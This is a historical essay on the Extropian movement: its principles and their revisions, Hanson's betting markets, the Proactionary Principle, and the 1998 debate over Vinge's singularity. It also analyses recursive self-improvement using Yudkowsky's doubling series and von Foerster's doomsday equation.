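More set out the movement's beliefs in the Extropian Principles, which he first published in the magazine's sixth issue and revised for more than a decade. By the mid-1990s there were five principles, which members remembered by the phrase "Best do it so" (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*). *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) gives the fullest version.

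"Boundless Expansion" meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and eventually a home in space. A version from August 1992, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, also listed "personal power" and "infinite existence" as goals, but by 1996 More had softened these to "effectiveness" and "advancing without end". In 1998 he renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress". More (2000) explained to the list that many people had taken the old name to mean growth for growth's sake, as if extropians wanted to "pave over the universe".

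"Self-Transformation" asked members to improve themselves through reasoning and experiment, with the help of drugs, meditation, computers or anything else that worked. More wanted people to judge the risks of such experiments for themselves, and he promised to resist any government that tried to judge for them. In 1996 he listed cryonics and uploading among the possible ways of conquering death, but the same passage in the 1998 version mentions neither.

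"Dynamic Optimism" called for a positive attitude that leads to action. "Intelligent Technology" treated machines as an extension of the human mind and held that people would eventually merge with them. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but refused to "cringe before the unfamiliar". In 1998 he added that technology is a means of improving life, not an end in itself.

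The political principle was "Spontaneous Order", meaning order that arises from many separate choices without anyone planning it. For More, the main example was the free market, but he also saw such orders in evolution, ecosystems and the brain. Some extropians wanted to use markets inside computers. In "agoric computing", programs would bid for processor time and disk space, so an urgent job could go first by outbidding the others. In the 1996 text, More wrote that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent people share power and coordinate their plans by trading.

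### From spontaneous order to open society

More (1998) posted a draft of version 3.0 to the email list that September. It had seven principles, and he hoped its tone would feel "more sober". This first draft still included spontaneous order, but on 11 October More (1998) announced that he was dropping it, along with "any talk of markets as fundamental".

Max More still thought markets were usually the best way to organize things, and would be for quite a while. But J. Maxwell Legg, another member of the list, had proposed an economy that allocated goods without money, and More decided that extropians could accept such a system if somebody made it work, but not a central authority that forbade experiments.

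The replacement principle was called "Open Society", which recalls Karl Popper's book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In the final version of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) treated laws and economic systems as means to happiness and progress. He supported the rule of law and even accepted rigid, bureaucratic organizations, as long as people were free to leave them. When he removed the term "spontaneous order" from the list of principles, he added Popper's book to the recommended reading, along with one by Friedrich Hayek, the economist most closely associated with the term. By 2003 he had also changed his mind about democracy. The version in *The Principles of Extropy*, reprinted by Cordeiro, has the heading "Open Society — Information and Democracy".

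Politics may have contributed to the change. The political theorists Bell and Taillandier find in *Cosmos-Politanism* that most extropians wanted private companies to take over even policing and defence. In 1998 Bostrom and others founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views. Bostrom also commented on drafts of More's new version. But the reason More gave was that he valued the freedom to experiment above any particular result of it. His opposition to coercion, even for "the good of the whole", appears in both versions.

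In 1996 More had written that accelerating progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us, to a Singularity". The 1998 revision also dropped this mention of the singularity, but kept the claim that progress was accelerating. Extropians could therefore accept their movement's whole creed without expecting a sudden break in history.

Walker (2000), a member who had chanted the old principles for years, disliked the milder wording and complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* that "PRACTICAL optimism is not going to get us into space". Max More denied that he was trying to be politically correct. He said he saw the principles as "more like attractors than axioms", meaning ideas that extropian thinking tended towards rather than premises it started from.

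### The case for confidence

The extropians' first reason for confidence was past progress. Living standards had risen, and More wrote that more people were now doing research on ageing, computers and other key technologies than in all earlier history. The FAQ explains the acceleration of progress as a feedback loop. Farming fed a larger population, which had more people to come up with ideas, so the next invention came sooner.

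The FAQ also extends the trend in computing to estimate when the singularity might come. It assumes that a brain has a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each, and that each connection can fire up to a thousand times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits a second. In 1998 an ordinary PC handled about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, so a hundred PCs, which cost about as much as hiring an engineer, had about 1/50,000 of a brain's computing power. If computers doubled in power for the price every two years, the same money would buy as much computing power as a brain has in about 32 years, around 2030. The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess. Like Moravec's forecast, the calculation covers only the hardware.

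The extropians also needed a reason to expect the trend to continue, and they took one from Hayek. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them use it without anyone having to collect it. If a large copper mine floods, for example, the price of copper rises, so plumbers switch to plastic pipe and scrap dealers start buying old cable, even if they have never heard of the mine. Max More believed that prices would encourage saving, substitution and invention in this way whenever a resource ran short, so no one would ever need to limit growth.

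In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Apolline Taillandier identifies this faith in the market's ability to organize knowledge as one of several liberal ideas about what would bring humanity to a posthuman future. The weakness of this faith is that prices carry information only about things that people own and trade. More's answer, which he gave to McClellan, was that private ownership of resources, including the air, might help protect the environment.

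The extropians also trusted technological progress because they thought people could correct their mistakes. More held that every belief, including his own principles, might be wrong and should be open to criticism. He wanted societies to try many solutions at once, which he called "social parallel processing". If ten clinics each test a different treatment for ageing and only one works, everybody can copy it, whereas a ministry that picks one treatment for the whole country has nothing to compare it with. But trial and error works only if people notice their mistakes in time and survive them. More also warned that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, and he described extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach".

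Finally, the extropians thought that optimism was useful whether or not the future looked bright. A chemist who is sure that nobody can slow ageing won't look for a drug that does, which makes it less likely that one will be found. More contrasted this active optimism with "passive faith", the belief that God, the state or visiting aliens will solve our problems. In 1998 he renamed the principle "Practical Optimism" to stress that it did not mean sitting back and waiting. A few months later, after Yudkowsky had written "screw dynamic optimism", More replied that the principle did not imply a future without dangers, according to the exchange Yudkowsky (1999) quoted on the list.

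Members also used the idea to encourage one another. In September 1997 a subscriber wrote that she was ill and falling behind, and that her situation could only get worse as everything accelerated. Fabulich (1997) replied by reposting More's essay on dynamic optimism, which he called "what makes extropy great".

This is a reasonable rule for living, but More did not always keep it separate from prediction. In 1996 he wrote that reaching the extropians' goals "requires only that we believe in ourselves", work hard and revise our strategies. That is a very confident forecast, because it rules out goals that hard work cannot reach, and in 1998 he deleted the word "only".

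### Betting on the truth

Hanson designed an institution that combined the extropians' trust in markets with their trust in criticism. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions tend to reward "being popular, rather than being right". In *Idea futures*, an article for the eighth issue of *Extropy*, Hanson (1992) proposed betting markets on disputed questions, from public policy to the nature of the universe. People could then treat the market odds as the best available expert opinion.

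Suppose a ticket pays $1 if somebody builds one of Drexler's assemblers by the end of 2010, and nothing otherwise. If tickets trade at 20 cents, the price implies a probability of 20 per cent. An engineer who thinks the chance is 35 per cent should buy. A hundred tickets cost her $20, and by her estimate they are worth $35. She gains $80 if someone builds the machine in time and loses $20 if nobody does. A chemist who puts the chance at 5 per cent should sell her the tickets, since he receives $20 and expects to pay out $5 on average. The price rises if people who share the engineer's view bet more money than people who share the chemist's.

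In a betting market, people who know something can profit from it, and pundits who are confidently wrong lose money until they stop betting, so nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are.

The price equals the probability only if the stakes earn interest while everyone waits. If they earn nothing and a bank pays 5 per cent a year, a dollar due in fifteen years is worth about 48 cents today, so a price of 20 cents would imply a probability of about 42 per cent. The bet also needs a question that a judge can settle and winners who are alive to collect, so it is of little use for estimating the chance of human extinction. Some readers of Hanson's article built a play-money version for the web, and the magazine covered it in issue 16, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*.

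### How the technologies fitted together

Several of the extropians' favourite technologies depended on the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had described. Freezing a patient damaged the body, but the FAQ says that most of the damage consisted of large cracks whose edges still matched, like jigsaw pieces. Robots small enough to enter a cell might one day repair it, along with whatever had killed the patient. Nanotechnology would also provide the instruments and computers needed for uploading, and an uploaded mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain. Desktop factories that could copy themselves would make everyone rich.

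So a person who died in 1995 could hope to stay frozen until the machines existed, and then live on in a repaired body or a computer. David Krieger, who wrote these answers, thought full nanotechnology could come in as little as ten years, though his own guess was 20 or 25.

The future the extropians imagined also included digital cash. Finney explained in the magazine how electronic money could protect people's privacy, and Szabo described "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically. More wrote about Hayek's proposal to let private currencies compete with government ones. Together these ideas might let people trade and keep their promises without relying on a state. People who planned to live for centuries also had good reason to care who controlled their savings. Finney later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, and Alcor froze his body in 2014.

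So much depended on nanotechnology that its failure would have damaged most of the plan. The FAQ presents cryonics as a bet that nobody can lose, using a table by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. If you sign up and cryonics works, you live. In every other case you are dead, as you would have been anyway. The table leaves out the price and the odds. Suppose that revival requires the freezing to preserve the mind, nanotechnology to succeed, the company to survive and somebody in the future to take the trouble. If each of these has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of revival is about 6 per cent. Hibbert and colleagues concede that revival is far from certain. It may still be worth paying for, depending on what else a person could do with the money.

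### The Proactionary Principle

By 2004 the extropians faced organized opposition from conservative critics who wanted limits on cloning and other ways of altering human beings. The institute held an online summit that year to answer them. More responded by proposing the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle in environmental law.

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under a mild one, governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting when serious harm is possible. Under a stronger one, anyone who wants to introduce a new technology must first show that it is safe. Max More started from the value of being free to innovate, and placed the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He thought they should judge risks by the science and not by public alarm, make any restriction proportionate to the likely harm, and count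 what people lose by going without the technology.

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 4,000 people before doctors noticed. Five years of further tests would settle the question. Under a strong precautionary rule, the company must wait. Under More's rule, it must also consider the 5,000 patients who would die during the tests. The expected number of deaths from the defect is 200, so the company should sell the drug now. But if the defect could kill ten million people, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives, and the company should wait. More's principle therefore doesn't always favour going ahead, but applying it requires a decent estimate of the risk, which is hardest to get for an untried technology.

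When Extropy Institute closed in May 2006, it chose this principle as the idea most worth carrying forward. *Next Steps* (2006), a letter to members from its president, Natasha Vita-More, declared the institute's mission "essentially completed". *Extropy Institute Closes*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was more restrained. It observed that transhumanism was "hardly a household word", though it had become prominent enough for the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to call it the world's most dangerous idea.

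## Did the extropians accept the sudden break?

Most of the leading extropians did not accept the idea of a sudden break. They expected machines to surpass people one day and progress to speed up a great deal, but several argued that the change would take decades and that the economy would absorb it much as it had absorbed earlier inventions. The best record of their reasons is the debate on Vinge's idea that Hanson organized in 1998.

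### How Hanson set up the debate

Hanson had noticed that conversations about the singularity wandered and seldom tested any one claim, so he planned a discussion of Vinge's version alone. Hanson (1998) set out the terms in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*: written comments of up to 1,500 words, a reply from Vinge by 1 September, and then two weeks of open argument on the extropians' email list.

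Hanson published the list of the 34 people he invited, who included Good, Moravec, Minsky and Drexler. None of these four was among the 13 who wrote comments, so some of the people who had done most to build the case for superhuman machines took no part in defending it. The 13 were not all extropians. They included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, and the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen.

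The open debate began on 6 September. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked people to state their claims clearly before arguing about them, and to offer evidence "rather than just declaring our beliefs". Vinge had warned that his university work might make his replies slow and brief, according to *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998).

### More's surge

More doubted two assumptions he found in Vinge's scenario. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once machines reached the human level. The second was that it would change everything within weeks at most.

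Most people Vinge talked to had trouble believing in human-level machines, but thought that the rest would follow if somebody built one. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned the next step. He agreed that engineers could get what Vinge called weak superhumanity just by running such a machine faster. But he argued that the fast mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought a few of these minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring swift improvements but not a radical break.

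He was more doubtful about a better kind of mind. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make people cleverer. A machine might think faster than any one scientist, but a community of researchers can also go faster by dividing up the work. He thought speed would not help much without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

The comparison overlooks how easily a machine could experiment on itself. A cognitive scientist can't copy a colleague's brain, change a few connections and run the two versions side by side, but programmers do this with software every day. Although More was right that the experiments would still need good ideas, being able to run them this easily would give the machine an advantage that no human researcher has had.

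More's economic argument is better, because it applies even if a superintelligence appears overnight. To change the world, the machine would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless somebody had already developed nanotechnology and advanced robots, physical changes would take time. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". As evidence, he cited computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

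Suppose a new aircraft engine takes ten years to develop. Engineers spend four years designing it and six building prototypes, testing them and getting approval from regulators. If a machine cuts the design work to an afternoon, the engine arrives in six years. Development is then about 1.7 times as fast, and making the machine another thousand times faster would change almost nothing. A believer in the sudden break would reply that a superhuman designer might need one prototype instead of twenty, which would shorten the six years too. More's case depends on how much of the delay intelligence can't remove, and he didn't estimate that.

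More repeated the argument four years later in an exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). They discussed three possible meanings of "singularity": a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything, a runaway AI that leaves people behind, and a surge. More expected the surge, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with mid-century as his best guess. He thought people would probably stop ageing before anyone became superintelligent. He also complained that most forecasts were purely technical and ignored the economic, political, cultural and psychological factors that might slow things down.

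Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends. Ethical and legal obstacles, he wrote, were like stones in a river, and progress would flow around them. But he did not defend a literal break, because exponential growth never becomes infinite, though it may look infinite to somebody who can't keep up. The two men disagreed mainly about how fast the surge would be and what could slow it.

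In 1998 More contrasted the surge he forecast with a singularity. By 2002 he was calling it one kind of singularity, though his forecast had hardly changed. Counting believers by their use of the word would therefore suggest that he had gone from sceptic to believer.

### Hanson and the easy improvements

Hanson criticized Vinge's forecast but also accepted much of it. He thought that uploads and other new kinds of mind would probably appear within a century and might bring spurts of economic growth. But he rejected the argument that an explosion would follow from smarter machines building smarter machines.

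He thought some people were picturing a single engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter and then repeats the task with its improved mind. This leads to an explosion only if the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes 100 days and the task stays equally hard, the second takes about 99 days and the third about 98, and the engineer completes infinitely many improvements in less than 28 years. But if each improvement is 2 per cent harder to find than the one before, the second takes about 101 days and the third about 102, and the engineer keeps slowing down for ever.

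Hanson expected the task to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder.

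The engineers are the strongest example because their work comes closest to the loop in Good's argument. Finney had made a similar point on the list in 1996, that engineers already relied on fast computers to build faster ones, so the feedback loop was already running and producing ordinary exponential growth. The other examples are weaker. A student, for instance, can't redesign her own brain. All of the examples also keep human beings in the loop, and nobody in 1998 had any data on a loop without them.

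Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence gives a one-time gain in output. Suppose better software lets an insurance company handle 20 per cent more claims with the same staff. Its output rises by a fifth that year, but not the next year unless the software improves again. Vinge could only reply that the software would keep improving. So this argument is weak on its own, and the case against an explosion depends mostly on the easy improvements running out.

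Hanson thought explosive growth was possible. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes two modes for the world economy. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things now limits the rate of return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits how much people invest. Historical trends suggested that the economy might switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years. A new technology could bring the switch forward, but only if it raised returns enormously.

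On the second day of the open debate, Hanson argued that timing was now the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would accept that in a billion years our descendants might be superhuman and very hard for us to imagine, but Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's reason was that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. Hanson objected that progress had become much faster over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster than before, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on economic growth.

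Finney suggested that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that in a few decades their total power could exceed that of all human brains. Yudkowsky said that computers weren't intelligent, so their speed made no difference yet. Hanson conceded that Finney's view of growth might be plausible, but it implied that the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

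An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year and is 32 times as large after a decade. At its 1990s growth rate, the world economy took about twenty years to double. Even the sceptics in this debate could therefore wonder whether growth that would have astonished most other economists was too slow to count as a sudden break.

### Chislenko and the giraffe

Alexander Chislenko no longer expected any single moment at which progress would become infinitely fast or break off unpredictably, because he had already seen people get excited about several curves. The first was population, which for a time seemed to follow a law that led to infinity. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed.

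He thought this was a natural mistake. People pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often the thing that is about to peak, and in the excitement all of history looks like a preparation for it. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. (A boy who is a metre tall at the age of five would get there before he was seventeen.)

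Chislenko also doubted that better hardware alone would produce intelligence. If engineers could model a small insect now and had a million times the memory and speed in forty years, he argued, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Better design methods would have to come from slow human designers or from artificial evolution. Evolution needs a great many trials, which would be too dangerous to run on the control software of a nuclear power plant.

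Vinge agreed that people favour the parameters that are about to peak, but replied that computing still deserved special attention because it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. That is a reasonable answer to the point about fashion. But the example of the fast insects is an objection to that connection, and he did not answer it separately.

### Could people understand superhuman minds?

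The commentators were hardest on Vinge's claim that nobody could know what would follow the singularity. He had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people.

Bostrom complained that the term "the singularity" mixed the claims about speed, superhuman minds and an unknowable future, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He was willing to believe the first two and still doubt the last. He pointed out that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it rules out any knowledge of the world after the singularity. If that were true, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what any action would lead to.

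He then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. It would have whatever values its makers gave it, and enough power to reshape the world to suit them. Predicting the future would therefore mean working out what the most influential people would want when they built it. If they valued pleasure above all, for example, matter would gradually end up in the arrangement that produced the most pleasure, even if nobody today can say what that arrangement is. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, since history would settle on one of a few tracks and follow it to the end. He mentioned that a serious mistake might give the machine values its makers never intended, but he did not ask how likely that was. If it is likely, studying the makers tells us little about what their machine will do.

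Bostrom was more willing than More or Hanson to expect sudden change. He believed that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to the other, and that with adequate hardware, the software might take as little as a few years to develop. He rejected the idea that the future was unknowable, but still thought the change might be abrupt.

Hanson objected to the comparison between humans and goldfish. A goldfish fails to understand people, he argued, because it can't handle abstract ideas at all. Humans can, and theories of language and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express almost anything, and narrow ones. A general mind can understand a great deal if someone explains it with enough time and detail. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a new one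 with far more memory, and saw no reason to believe it was like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch.

This shows that people could understand such minds in principle, which may not be much use in practice. A clerk could follow a program of a trillion steps by hand, but at one step a second it would take her nearly 32,000 years. Hanson answered that kind of worry by arguing that groups already understand and manage things too complex for any one member.

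Finney asked how well insects understand people. A butterfly knows nothing about human life, but it correctly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which sometimes saves it from a net. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Such predictions would offer limited protection, since avoiding nets doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

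Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that the world after superhuman AI would be truly unpredictable, because we would then have to treat every possibility as equally likely. To predict something, in his view, is to give some outcomes more probability than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability.

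Nielsen argued that people could at least rule some futures out. If relativity is right, even a superintelligence almost certainly can't send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, and their proof used only facts that had been available since the 1920s. There might be more limits of this kind that nobody has found yet. Nielsen admitted that these were arguably not the most interesting limits, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics. That is a large gap, because most people want to know how they and their children would live.

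He also questioned whether superhuman machines would take over at all. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that both humans and bacteria have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and replied that the machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, though some "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck in our part of the universe.

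Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson on unknowability in general, although his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim. He was willing to defend a milder version, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand.

### Finney's social shear

During the argument about timing, Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure. New ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together. Finney called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose parts slide in different directions, and warned that such strain often ends in catastrophe.

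Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could carry out, and that the rate at which society could absorb changes had long limited progress. If he was right, many more new ideas might change little. A hospital that needs five years to adopt one new treatment won't adopt it any faster because the journals now describe fifty. But this answer is about the average, while Finney was worried about the gap between the fastest people and the slowest, which can grow even if the average barely moves.

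Anders Sandberg had considered that distance in his written comment. A new technology usually starts with a few rich or enthusiastic users, then spreads quickly, and levels off once most people have it. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie-nalle", or yuppie's teddy bear. By 1998 much of the population owned one, and having one no longer set a person apart. Newer technologies also seemed to spread faster than older ones. Sandberg thought this would limit the differences between people, as long as new inventions did not arrive faster than old ones spread.

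He also doubted that a small group could leave everybody else behind. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists from more fields, so a group must be above some minimum size to keep developing technology by itself. He guessed that this minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This is a strong argument about groups of humans, but it would be much weaker against a machine that could learn every speciality and then copy itself.

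Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a lasting shear. He replied to Finney that when feedback makes a system unstable, things usually go all the way to one side. Nanotechnology under superhuman control, he argued, would take over the whole world or none of it, not just the rich parts. Vinge also doubted that old habits and equipment would slow change much. He expected new technology to be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. But he did foresee sharp inequality, with something like a Third World scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block".

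### How the debate ended

On the list in mid-September, Vinge kept to his two modest claims, that superhuman minds were plausible and that later progress would be harder to understand. Neither claim was about how quickly anything would happen afterwards. When More challenged him on speed, Vinge pointed to his old analogy with evolution and said he thought the transition would be "superfast". His message to the list included a ranking of scenarios but no answer to Hanson's two objections about growth.

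On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's idea was specific enough to hold people's attention, but now concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about dates and speed, but these were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them. Hanson compared him to Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not publicly defended his private opinions about how soon it would come.

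This was a little harsh, since the analogy with evolution is a reason of sorts. But an analogy gives no rate of growth, so nobody could check it against the historical figures. Yudkowsky had seen this problem a few days earlier. He agreed with Vinge but thought people could not debate the idea until somebody turned it into a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. His own attempt used Moore's law, and Hanson began criticizing it on 18 September.

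Three days after the debate closed, Hanson was still asking for analysis. A member, John Clark, had predicted a twenty-year period in which the world would change beyond recognition. Clark said that everyone was a bit sloppy about social science because nobody knew much about it. Hanson replied that Clark was using this belief as an excuse for not defending his prediction. Mitchell Porter, who had proposed a table with a cell for every combination of assumptions about the future, ended with a joke. He said he had discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

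### How many extropians expected a break?

Nearly all the extropians who took part expected minds greater than ours to exist eventually. They could believe this without expecting a sudden break, and most of the movement's leading thinkers did. Of the thirteen commentators, only Yudkowsky presented a rapid and complete break as certain. Bostrom took a fast transition seriously, and so did Broderick, who put the steep part of the curve more than a decade away. Hanson, More, Chislenko, Sandberg, Sullivan and Peter McCluskey all had doubts. The thirteen are not a fair sample, though, because Hanson had asked for critical comments, and people who saw nothing wrong with the idea had less reason to respond.

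The movement's official texts also avoided the idea of a sudden break. Hibbert and colleagues define the singularity as the time when technological progress is most rapid, before physical limits slow it down. This is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve, and it need not be sudden. They give Vinge's horizon as a different definition, and expect it to recede as people approach it. McCluskey, a co-author, told Vinge that the word "singularity" encouraged silly interpretations and proposed "the transcendence" instead. That same autumn, More dropped the singularity from the Extropian Principles.

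However, belief in a break was common in everyday talk on the list. When Yudkowsky proposed in 1996 to recruit outsiders with a letter headed "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", Finney doubted the date and noted that some members used "singularity" to mean a literally infinite rate of progress. By January 1999 Sandberg had grown tired of the belief. He thought a "Swell", in which the whole of society speeds up, was more likely than a "Spike", in which a few individuals take over. He imagined "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism", which sold light and medium singularities but no history without one. The joke suggests that more than one or two people on the list believed in the spike.

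Some transhumanists thought outsiders exaggerated the idea of a sudden break. In January 2002 a member replied to a description of the movement's politics, objecting that it defined the extropians' singularity as an "abrupt rupture in social life". The member wrote that this definition was popular with outsiders but much rarer among transhumanists.

The closest thing to a count of who accepted the sudden break is a much later survey of a different group. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports a survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which wanted transhumanism to have a more egalitarian politics. Almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, and a quarter supported only transhumanism. Only 52 per cent of the singularity's supporters agreed that new technologies would cause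 "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050", compared with 31 per cent of everyone else. About half of the singularity's supporters therefore did not endorse a sudden break by 2050, though some of them may have expected one later.

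## Can self-improving machines produce runaway growth?

In theory, self-improving machines can produce runaway growth, as long as each improvement speeds up research by more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down. Most people in the 1998 debate argued about this without numbers. Yudkowsky had at least tried a calculation in a 1996 essay, published when he was seventeen.

### Four years to infinity

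The essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Human engineers do the work behind each doubling. Yudkowsky imagined that programs as intelligent as those engineers take over the job, running on the same computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they fit two years of work into one, and the next doubling takes a year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

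2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An endless series of doublings therefore fits into four years. The essay's opening lines end the series with the word "Singularity". Papworth (2005) copied these lines onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

The sum does not show when the four years begin. In the version of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998, computers would match the human brain in about 2035, but in the version Papworth copied, the date was 2021.

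Yudkowsky's sum also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one takes h times as much as the last. If h is 1.5, the second doubling needs three years of work at the original speed, but the researchers now think twice as fast and finish in a year and a half. Each doubling takes h/2 times as long as the one before, so the whole series adds up to

total time = 4 / (2 − h) years, if h is less than 2.

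If h is exactly 2, the work gets harder as quickly as the machines get faster, so every doubling takes two years. If h is more than 2, the machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Mathematicians can describe the same process with a single equation:

dI/dt = k Iᵖ

Here, I is the machines' ability, t is time and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how strongly present ability affects the speed of further improvement. When p is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. When p is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that I reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The equation matches the series if p = 2 − log₂ h.

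| h | p | Successive doublings, in years | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.42 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.07 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 40 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never ends |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | never ends |

A small change in h near the threshold changes the total enormously, and Yudkowsky had no estimate of h in 1996.

### The day the population reached infinity

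A well-known formula with p close to 2 had already been in print for 36 years. *Doomsday*, published by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in November 1960, fitted the formula to estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years. The fitted formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Hart (2026) explains the sensible mechanism behind the formula in *News just in*. Unlike bacteria in a dish, people can think, so a larger population has more ideas about how to feed itself and grows faster. With p equal to 2, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and the doubling time is always half the time left until the end. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

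For decades the formula did very well. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of schedule. But by then new ideas no longer led to more births, because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 per cent a year by 1994, when the formula required about 3 per cent. The total population still fit the formula well, although the reason for the fit had been gone for a generation. Doomsday passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

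Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to act as a "people-stat". The exact day was a joke. The population researcher Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

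A curve of machine progress could likewise fit every past year and still fail because one link in the loop, such as the link from faster computers to faster research, has stopped working.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson (1996) challenged Yudkowsky's "recursive Moore's Law" almost immediately, in a two-sentence reply posted to the extropians' list on 17 November 1996. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

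He returned to the subject in September 1998, when he called Yudkowsky's calculation the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. This time he asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of chip improvement. If it was all of humanity's, chips should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time had not shrunk to match. If it was only computer engineers', their numbers had also grown greatly in recent decades without a matching change. He also doubted that hiring twice as many engineers next year would halve the doubling time. He did not have the data and asked whether anyone on the list did.

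Yudkowsky conceded the same day that his calculation was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He wrote that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". But he thought that it erred on the side of caution, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, machines that think better and not just faster.

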